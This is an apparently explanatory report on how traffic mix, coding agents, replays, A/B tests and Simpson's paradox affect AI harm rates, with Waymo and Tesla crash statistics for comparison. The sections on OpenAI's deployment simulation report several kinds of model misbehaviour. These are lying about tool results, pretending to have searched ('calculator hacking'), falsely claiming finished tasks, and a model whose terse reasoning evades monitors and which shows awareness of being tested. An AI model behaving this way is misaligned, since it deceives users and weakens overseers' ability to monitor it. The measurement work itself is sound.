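Sharma and colleagues also examined whether disempowerment potential had grown over time. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so they used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025 and rated them for disempowerment potential in the same way as before.

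The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment rose in the summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

The team checked whether a change in traffic mix could explain the increase. The six topics with the highest rates had all grown as a share of rated conversations. This alone would have raised the overall rate, since each topic contributes its share multiplied by its rate. But the rate within these topics also rose, so the change in topics can't explain the whole increase. Some of the rise within them could still come from a finer change in mix, for instance if more conversations about relationships were about divorce and fewer were about choosing presents.

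The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. But a new model that behaved worse should have caused a sudden jump at release, and the rise took several months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the releases fully explain it. Users may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started to rate conversations. The team thinks it less likely that users' lives became so much harder within a year.

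Another of their explanations is a denominator effect. People often give a thumbs down because the model has failed at something basic, so as models improve, people submit fewer of these ratings. Suppose that 1,000 ratings a month include 400 complaints about basic failures and 30 conversations with disempowerment potential, with no overlap. If improvements to Claude halve the complaints, the total falls to 800 and the share of ratings with disempowerment potential rises by a quarter, from 3% to 3.75%.

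Rated conversations are also unusual because people choose what to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations with signs of actual reality distortion, presumably because people who have adopted a false belief don't know that it's false. If users became more inclined to give a thumbs up when a chatbot agreed with them, these conversations would make up more of the sample without becoming more common on Claude.ai. The trend is good evidence that rated conversations changed, but it only weakly supports the claim that Claude itself became more harmful.

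### Conversations without users

For privacy reasons, the study looked at each conversation in isolation. The 1,140 severe cases could involve 1,140 people, or 200 people with five or six conversations each, so nobody can calculate a rate per user from them. If some users account for several cases each, the published ranges are also somewhat too narrow.

The rates of actual harm are probably too low, because harm counts as actual only if the user mentions it in the same conversation. Suppose a woman sends her sister an angry message that Claude wrote, and regrets it two days later. If she tells Claude in a new conversation, or never tells it at all, the original conversation counts only as potential harm. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound.

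Counting conversations also leaves out how long the severe ones are. Many of the groups the study describes involve dozens of exchanges, and some involve 200 or more. If severe conversations averaged 40 exchanges and all others averaged 5, the severe ones would make up 0.076% of conversations but about 0.6% of exchanges.

Finally, the results come from one chatbot. Sharma and colleagues expect the rates to differ considerably between companies, partly because the models behave differently and attract different people. They published their grading instructions so that other developers can run the same analysis.

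### Coding on OpenRouter

On some services, coding traffic has grown by more than the doubling assumed above. OpenRouter passes requests from developers and apps to more than 300 models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that programming rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year.

Programming requests are much longer than others because they often include large amounts of existing code. Aubakirova and colleagues found that they average three to four times the length of general-purpose requests. If programming made up half of all tokens, it would therefore make up only 20% to 25% of requests. Adding that much harmless programming traffic would cut a harm rate per token by half, but a harm rate per request by only a fifth to a quarter.

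The starting figure of 11% is less certain than the later one because OpenRouter had consistent topic labels only from May 2025. The labels come from an automated classifier run on up to the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts. The sample includes only customers who agreed to share data in exchange for a discount.

A few large customers can also affect the mix. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that heavy enterprise users may influence parts of their data. If one company ran a harmless coding job that increased the platform's tokens by 10% for a week, the harm rate per token would fall by 9%, then return to its previous level when the job finished. A developer that had just released a new model could easily attribute the drop to the model.

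The mix of uses also differs between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and proprietary models. On OpenRouter, roleplay made up more than half of the tokens for open-weight models, and programming only 15% to 20%. Proprietary models handled most of the programming. Comparing the two groups' overall harm rates would therefore partly mean comparing roleplay with coding.

### Personal use on ChatGPT

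Coding has become less common on the consumer version of ChatGPT. OpenAI classifies a million messages a month from adult users and publishes the results in the OpenAI Signals dataset. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews all 24 files of the October 2026 release.

| Kind of request | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
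| Practical guidance, including health and fitness | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Anything related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The last row overlaps with the others, because a request about writing or programming may also be for work.

Much of the shift away from work had probably happened by mid-2025. In a 2025 study of ChatGPT that used the same classification prompts, Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work use was already above 70% in June 2025. It was about 68% in September 2026. A comparison starting in the summer of 2025 would therefore show little change in the balance between work and personal use.

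The share of requests from people aged 65 and over tripled, from 0.9% to 2.7%, while the share from those aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the dataset probably underrepresents business and technical use, because it leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex. Some programmers missing from the data may have moved to Codex, so the figures don't show that people use OpenAI's models less for coding.

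The difference in mix could raise the estimate of 76,000 conversations a day by more than half, without any change in how the model behaves. Suppose that severe potential for reality distortion never occurred in conversations about software, and occurred at the same rate in all other conversations on ChatGPT and Claude.ai. If 4.6% of ChatGPT's conversations were about software, instead of Claude.ai's 40%, the estimate for 100 million conversations would be about 121,000. This adjustment is rough, because OpenAI counts messages, not conversations, and includes maths and data analysis in the same category as software.

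OpenAI could make such calculations much more reliable by publishing a harm rate beside each share. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) describes how the company already sorts consumers' work requests into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries. Harm rates for a few broad segments would be more useful for safety than this detailed breakdown alone.

### Claude.ai and the API

Anthropic (2026) reported in its March Economic Index that coding tasks were moving from Claude.ai to its API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. These tasks still made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations.

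Personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes part of the drop in coursework to winter holidays in some countries, and also mentions a wave of new, more casual users. People who had just joined used Claude for personal matters in 44% of their conversations, compared with 38% for those who had joined a year earlier.

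If most of the risk lies in personal conversations, an advertising campaign that brings in many new users could raise Claude.ai's harm rate. The rate might then fall gradually as those users got used to the product and used it more for work, though Anthropic points out that long-standing users may have differed from newer ones from the start.

The mix of uses also varies by day of the week. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of chats on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support and medical information. These figures include chats in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks.

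Suppose that harm occurs in 200 of every 100,000 personal conversations and 20 of every 100,000 others. The overall rate would be 83 per 100,000 on a weekday and 110 on a weekend day. A developer that released a model on Monday and compared its first two days with the weekend before would see the rate fall by about a quarter, even if the two models were identical. Comparing whole weeks avoids this problem but doesn't remove the effects of holidays and deadlines. In the two days up to the American tax deadline in April, for example, conversations about tax were about eight times as common as on an average day in May.

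### How agents multiply requests

An agent works in a loop. When a user asks it to fix a bug, the software around the model sends it the user's message and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file. The software opens the file, adds the contents to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which replies with its next call. If the agent makes 30 calls one after another, the job takes 31 requests to the model, although the user asked for only one thing.

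The effect on a harm rate can be large. Suppose a service handles 1,000 chat questions and 100 coding jobs in an hour, and gives two harmful replies, both in chat.

| | Chat | Coding | Total | Harm per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 182 |
| Requests, with 31 for each coding job | 1,000 | 3,100 | 4,100 | 49 |
| Requests, with 61 for each coding job | 1,000 | 6,100 | 7,100 | 28 |

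Coding accounts for 9% of the tasks but at least three quarters of the requests. When the agent starts to work in smaller steps, the harm rate per request falls by more than 40%, even though the tasks are the same and the same two people received harmful replies.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits work into smaller API calls, and Anthropic's Economic Index labels them as distinct tasks. Anthropic can therefore record more tasks without people giving Claude more jobs.

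The number of tokens grows even faster than the number of requests, because the software sends the whole history with each request. If the first request has 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the last of the 31 requests has 35,000 tokens, and the 31 together total 620,000. A count that includes input tokens, like OpenRouter's, counts the user's original question 31 times.

Counting user messages has the opposite effect. In Anthropic's June report, the typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. If bloggers switched to Claude Code, they would send fewer messages, which would raise the harm rate per user message.

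The effect of agents also depends on whether a developer counts users or tokens. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compares the use of Codex and ChatGPT in the 28 days to 11 June 2026. The last column of this table shows how ChatGPT's harm rate per output token would change if OpenAI added in Codex's tokens and Codex produced none of the same kind of harm.

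| Accounts | Users who used Codex | Output tokens from Codex | Fall in the harm rate per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Under 1% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% | 99.8% |

For individual accounts, including Codex would hardly change a harm rate per user, because it could add at most about 1% to the number of users. The average Codex user, however, produces at least 20 times as many tokens with Codex as the average user does with ChatGPT.

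Among engineers at outside organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens, but the average engineer got only 26.8% of their tokens from it, since many didn't use it at all. Codex traffic would therefore dilute a harm rate much less if a developer averaged the engineers' individual rates than if it pooled all their tokens.

Agents are also taking on longer tasks. In a sample of individual Codex users, the share who had sent at least one request that would take a skilled person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026, according to a language model's estimates. An agent has more chances to cause harm in a longer task, so the harm rate per task can rise even if the rate per action stays the same.

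More than 10% of Codex users also ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Even hours of use would therefore be an ambiguous unit, because one hour of a person's time might include three hours of agents' work.

### Shifts that dilute and shifts that concentrate

Harm in personal conversations, such as encouraging a delusion, makes up a smaller share of total traffic when technical traffic grows and a larger share when technical traffic shrinks. The table below gives the size of each effect under simple assumptions. For the rows on shifts in kinds of use, the assumptions are that the harm occurs only outside the row's category (work, technical or media requests) and that its rate outside that category stays the same. Each row shows the effect of one change by itself, so adding the rows doesn't give their combined effect.

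| Change in use | Effect on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| Non-work use of consumer ChatGPT grows from 48.4% to 67.8% of requests | Up 40% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis shrink from 13.5% to 4.6% of those requests | Up 10% |
| Image and other media requests grow from 2.0% to 8.8% of them | Down 7% |
| Personal use of Claude.ai grows from 35% to 42% of conversations | Up 20% |
| Each user sends 50% more messages but meets no more harm | Down 33% per message, no change per user |

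The last row uses a figure from OpenAI, which found that people send 50% more ChatGPT messages a day six months after signing up.

The same company can face both kinds of shift at once. Suppose ChatGPT gives 20 harmful replies per 100,000 personal messages and none for work messages. The overall rate would be 9.7 per 100,000 with the mix of July 2024 and 13.6 with the mix of September 2026. If OpenAI then included an equal number of harmless requests from Codex, the rate would halve to 6.8. OpenAI could correctly report a 40% rise for consumer ChatGPT or a 30% fall for both products together, even though the model had not changed.

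Coding agents seldom reinforce a user's delusions, but they can delete files or leak passwords, and a grader that looks for harmful replies in chat may miss both. Adding agent traffic to the denominator without checking for these failures makes the whole service look safer, even though the traffic brings a new kind of risk.

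## Experiments that hold the traffic fixed

Between logs from before and after a release, both the model and the conversations change. An experiment can hold the conversations fixed by having the old and new models answer the same ones. OpenAI does this with deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues described in June 2026. They mainly use it to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release, but it can also show how much of a change in a harm rate comes from the model.

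### How deployment simulation works

Suppose someone asked ChatGPT for help with a tax form in January, when it ran GPT-5.2. The team keeps the conversation up to one of the user's messages, discards GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it, and has the unreleased GPT-5.4 write a new reply. They call the text they keep the prefix. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep the prefix of each.
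2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and work out what share of the new replies the grader flags. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare the result with the forecast.

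To see why this separates the model from the traffic, let r(B, 1) be the harm rate when model B answers the traffic of month 1. If the company replaces model A with model B in month 2, the change in its overall rate is

r(B, 2) − r(A, 1) = [r(B, 1) − r(A, 1)] + [r(B, 2) − r(B, 1)]

The two rates in the first pair of brackets differ only in the model, and those in the second differ only in the traffic. Ordinary logs contain r(A, 1) and r(B, 2), and the replay supplies r(B, 1). In the earlier example of chat and coding, the overall rate fell from 40.4 to 20.1 per 100,000. If the requests within each segment were alike in both months, replaying month 1's requests with month 2's model would give a rate of about 48.6. The model would then account for a rise of 8.2 per 100,000 and the traffic for a fall of 28.5.

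A fixed-mix rate gives the same 48.6, but an analyst must first divide the traffic into segments, and the rate doesn't correct for shifts within them. A replay needs no segments because it repeats the individual requests.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The grader checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 of them kinds of disallowed content, such as hate. The other nine included lying about tools (inventing or misstating a tool's results) and calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but made those for the two earlier models retrospectively.

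The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
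| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all three models, the forecasts correlated at 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-5.4's real rates run from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000, so a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common. Across the 20 published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the prediction, without any forecasting.

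Predicting changes in rates between models is a harder test. In disallowed content, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and OpenAI's tests on hard prompts did in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change. Across all 20 categories, simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of the large changes.

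But nobody knows before a release which changes will be large. For the 14 smaller changes in disallowed content, simulation predicted the direction correctly 8 times and the hard prompts did so 9 times, little better than chance.

For GPT-5.4, simulation also scored no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same (p = 0.66), though it gave the closer estimate in 11 of 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less, because the old rate was already close and simulation added errors of its own.

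Some of those errors were serious. Simulation implied that calculator hacking would fall by 85%, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast. Simulation also predicted a slight fall in replies that encourage emotional reliance, but these became 2.5 times as common. It correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple.

The comparison with the old rates was also sensitive to a small copying error. Williams and colleagues first copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Correcting the figure raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. They published the results from before and after the correction.

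### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed since the team collected the prefixes, or because the test environment differs from the real product. To separate these two causes, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. This replay used the same model and conversations as real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the environment or from chance. Comparing it with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations showed the effect of the changed prefixes.

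The environment caused most of the largest errors. In a perfectly realistic environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight there. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from the live product. They have since fixed this.

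This is good news for the method, because engineers can make a test environment more realistic but can't control what users ask. But it doesn't show that traffic is unimportant, since a factor of 2.5 is much larger than many of the changes companies report, such as the 40% rise in sexual content that OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of conversations were also only a few months apart, and both came from consumer chat.

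Another of the team's analyses suggests that rates can change a lot without a new model. For the median category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. The pattern reversed above the 75th percentile, so the biggest changes tended to come with new models.

Williams and colleagues warn that the weekly changes may not come from users, because OpenAI updates the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) and makes other adjustments during a deployment. Chance probably contributes too. If the weekly rates come from the same 200,000 GPT-5 conversations, spread over nearly 14 weeks, each week has about 15,000. A category with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce one or two flagged replies a week. Replaying each week's conversations with one model and one system prompt would remove this confound, but reducing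 the noise would require larger samples.

Until someone runs an experiment that holds the traffic fixed, a moderate change in a harm rate in the weeks around a release is weak evidence about the model. The team suggests taking prefixes from the most recent conversations, so that they resemble the traffic the new model will receive.

### Comparing one simulation with another

If the test environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, comparing two simulations cancels the distortion. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answer GPT-5.5's conversations. This comparison produced the forecast of 40% more sexual content, and also showed roughly 40% fewer disallowed replies about mental health. OpenAI counted a change as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and did not correct for testing many categories. If it had tested ten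 categories and none had really changed, about one would still have looked significant.

The distortion doesn't always affect both models equally. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the software that removes personal details from conversations may have caused some facts to be wrongly flagged as fabricated, and may have done so more often for one model than the other.

OpenAI also checked the environment by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use because it had since changed the simulation too much.

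Replaying a coding agent's work is harder, since an unreleased model with access to live systems could do real damage. A second model therefore simulates the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave this second model the original run, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses. They showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated runs. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this material and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

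OpenAI used this kind of simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many serious flags. Easier tasks can't explain the difference, but part of it might come from the monitor catching a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra tends to write shorter reasoning that often omits evidence a monitor needs.

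Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. A model may behave better than usual when it suspects a test. But when OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

### What a replay leaves out

The team found that changed prefixes mattered little, but it left out enterprise, API, Codex and Temporary Chat traffic, so the result can't show how much a surge of coding or enterprise customers would dilute OpenAI's overall rate.

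Sampling by message also gives heavy users more weight. Someone who sends 500 messages a week is 25 times as likely to supply a given prefix as someone who sends 20. The forecast therefore describes the typical message, not the share of people who will receive a harmful reply.

In a replay, the new model writes only one reply, in a conversation that the old model has already shaped. Suppose GPT-5.2 has spent 40 replies agreeing with a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him. GPT-5.4 might have calmed him down after three replies, but the replay doesn't measure that. Conversely, a model that gradually misleads people could look safe, because each of its replies would follow a sensible conversation with the old model.

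In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But their graders label one reply at a time, so their results give little information about harm that builds up over a conversation.

### WildChat as a public sample

Outsiders can replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat, but not ChatGPT's private ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of them. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons,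 where guessing would give 50%.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11 of those rates. That is accurate enough to tell common misbehaviour from rare, but not to detect a 40% change. The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Few WildChat conversations resemble agent work. About two thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a single greeting.

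A public sample is more useful for comparing companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer the same 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Using the same prompts kept differences between the companies' users from affecting the ranking, as they could in ShareChat. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, and the two rankings of those models were nearly identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias.

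If researchers ran every new model on the same public sample for years, growth in a company's coding business would not dilute the result. But the sample would become less like real use over time, and developers could train on it. A sensible compromise would be to add a new sample every year or two and run some models on both the old and new samples, so that the results can be linked.

### What live randomised tests add

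A live randomised test, or A/B test, gives the new model to some real users and the old model to others. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) describes the typical design, in which a company randomly diverts a fixed share of its traffic, such as 1%, to the new version. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker explain that if the company runs the test properly, the planned change is the only consistent difference between the groups, so it very probably caused any statistically significant effect. Holidays, news events and new customers affect both groups alike.

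Live tests also capture effects that a replay leaves out, because people have whole conversations with the new model, using real tools, and can change how much they talk to it and what about. If a warmer model draws people into companion chat, the results include the extra harm.

The choice of denominator still matters. A new model can lead people to send more messages, and the rate of harm per message can then fall while harm per person rises. Dividing by the number of users assigned to each group avoids this problem, because the model can't change that number.

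Detecting changes in rare harms requires large tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 harmful replies per 100,000, a developer would need about 780,000 replies in each group, and more if harmful replies cluster among the same users. At 22 messages per person per week, this is about 36,000 people in each group for one week. ChatGPT easily has enough users for such a test, but a small company would not.

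Random assignment can also go wrong. Lathia (2017) quotes a case from Microsoft in which a test of a new MSN home page for the US gave badly biased results because the group with the new page had many more visitors from outside the country. A developer can catch such mistakes by checking that both groups have the same traffic mix at the start.

A live test exposes people to a model that may be worse, so it makes sense to run a replay first and then start the live test with a small group. When a live experiment is not possible, *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (2023) recommends less trustworthy methods, including observational studies.

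### How changing the split can reverse the result

Companies often increase the new version's share of traffic in the middle of a test. Yelp's *Analyzing Experiments with Changing Cohort Allocations* (2021) describes starting at 10% to look for bugs, then going to 20% and then 50%. This limits the damage from a bad version, but it can create Simpson's paradox. In *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*, Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft report that the paradox makes it easy to pick the wrong winner.

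Suppose a chatbot service has a million conversations a day and harm is more common at weekends. The developer gives the new model 10% of conversations on Friday and 50% on Saturday.

| | Old model: conversations | Harmful | Rate per 100,000 | New model: conversations | Harmful | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 900,000 | 720 | 80 | 100,000 | 72 | 72 |
| Saturday | 500,000 | 600 | 120 | 500,000 | 540 | 108 |
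| Both days | 1,400,000 | 1,320 | 94 | 600,000 | 612 | 102 |

The new model's rate is 10% lower on each day but 8% higher over the two days together, because most of its conversations took place on the riskier day. Lathia quotes a real case from Microsoft in which the new version had a much larger share of users on the last two days of a test, so those days counted for more in its average clicks per user. This made it look worse than the old version.

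The same mistake can make a worse model look better. If the developer gave the new model 10% of traffic on Sunday and 50% on Monday, and the model's rate was 10% higher on both days, it would appear about 10% safer overall.

The problem arises only when the split and the underlying rate both change over time. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) notes that it also affects multi-armed bandits, programs that automatically send more traffic to whichever version is doing better. One solution is to calculate each model's rate for each day, then average the days using the same weights for both models. This is a fixed-mix rate with days as the segments. With equal weights for Friday and Saturday, the rates are 100 for the old model and 90 for the new one.

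## Crash and incident reports, with and without a denominator

Replays and live tests need a company's own traffic, which outsiders rarely get, so they mostly have to work from reports of things that went wrong, such as crashes, lawsuits and news stories. For most AI systems, nobody publishes how much the system is used. Self-driving cars are the main exception, because a car records every mile it drives.

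### Waymo's injury crashes per mile

Waymo is a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million of those miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. A crash counts if it hurt anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

To calculate the figure for human drivers, Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles, and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to human driving in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. Finally, it raises the number of human injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that are never reported to the police.

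Without that last step, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage about 74%. But Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, and it reports 82% fewer of those too.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
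| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The benchmark of 3.77 is the average of the five human rates, weighted by Waymo's miles in each area, so Waymo can't improve the comparison by moving cars to a place where everyone crashes less. The mix still has a small effect, because Waymo's advantage differs between cities. If nothing else changed, doubling its miles in the San Francisco area would raise the overall reduction from 82% to 85%, and doubling its miles in Los Angeles would lower it to 80%.

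The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) does so with hourly traffic data. Only 1.5% of human miles fall between midnight and 4 a.m., but human crash rates in those hours are 2 to 6 times the average. The share of Waymo's miles driven in those hours is about four times as large. If the night-time crash rate is four times the average, a human who drove at the same hours as Waymo's cars would crash about 14% more often than the average driver, so a benchmark that ignores the hour makes Waymo look slightly worse than it is. In a comparison over 127 million miles that matched place, day and hour, Waymo's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The hours between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. accounted for 189 of that difference.

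### The freeway pause

Road type affects crash rates as much as the hour does. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a study of five urban areas by Waymo staff, found that human drivers had 1.7 to 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways. A benchmark that combines all roads would therefore make a robotaxi look safer than it is if it drove only on freeways, and more dangerous than it is if it drove only on surface streets.

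On 11 November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), those places were the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The pause does not affect the figures to June, but it changes the mix of miles from November on.

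Suppose Waymo had driven a fifth of its miles on freeways, and its cars, like human drivers, had half as many injury crashes per mile there as on surface streets. With a surface-street rate of 0.67, the overall rate would be 0.60. If all the driving then moved to surface streets, the overall rate would rise by 11% even though the cars drove exactly as before. Passengers whose trips moved from freeways to city streets would be at more risk, but the increase would not be evidence that the software had changed.

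It is unclear whether the 271.3 million miles include freeway miles, which Waymo describes as limited. If a tenth of the total were freeway miles, a benchmark with the same share would be about 3.6 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 81%. The mismatch makes little difference now, but it would matter much more if freeway rides resumed and grew.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the speed of a car while a human driver watches the road. From 2018 to 2022, Tesla published quarterly reports of the average number of miles between crashes with and without Autopilot. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) reanalysed eleven quarters of these reports. On average, Teslas had 43% fewer crashes per mile on Autopilot than with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

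Drivers used the two modes on different roads. In a study of 28 cars, most of them Teslas, 93% of the miles on Autopilot were on fast roads, which Goodall treats as freeways, compared with 30% of the miles without it. In a national study of American drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as common per mile off the freeway as on it. Goodall assumed that this ratio also held for Teslas. He then recalculated the crash rates for both modes as if 28% of the miles in each had been on freeways, the share in the national study, which reduced Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 10%.

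| Crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Active safety only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021, as reported | 23.9 | 48.8 | −51% |
| Early 2021, adjusted for road type | 38.6 | 49.5 | −22% |
| Late 2019, as reported | 32.6 | 47.6 | −32% |
| Late 2019, adjusted for road type | 52.6 | 48.3 | +9% |

Even if Autopilot had made no difference on either kind of road, the raw figures would have shown 37% fewer crashes with it, because people used it more where crashes were rarer. In two of the eleven quarters, the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot than without it. Goodall applies the same road ratio to both modes, so Autopilot's estimated rate in those quarters was higher on both freeways and other roads but lower overall, an example of Simpson's paradox.

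Driver age also affects the crash rates. Tesla owners are concentrated between 50 and 70, and few are among the youngest drivers, who crash most. Reweighting to the ages of all licensed American drivers raises the crash rates by about 11%. This affects both modes alike, so the comparison between them doesn't change, but it would narrow any gap between Teslas and the average car.

The adjusted figure of 10% is uncertain because it depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01. With the lowest ratio that Scanlon and colleagues found for injury crashes, 1.7, Autopilot would have had about 19% fewer crashes. With the highest, 2.8, it would have had about 14% more. Tesla counts a crash when an airbag or similar restraint goes off, and in the national study airbag crashes were slightly more common per mile on freeways. With the ratio for airbag crashes, Autopilot would have had 47% fewer crashes, but that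 ratio is based on only about nine crashes, and Scanlon and colleagues found higher rates on surface streets at every level of severity. Road type probably explains most of Autopilot's apparent advantage, but we can't tell from these data whether Autopilot made driving a little safer or a little more dangerous.

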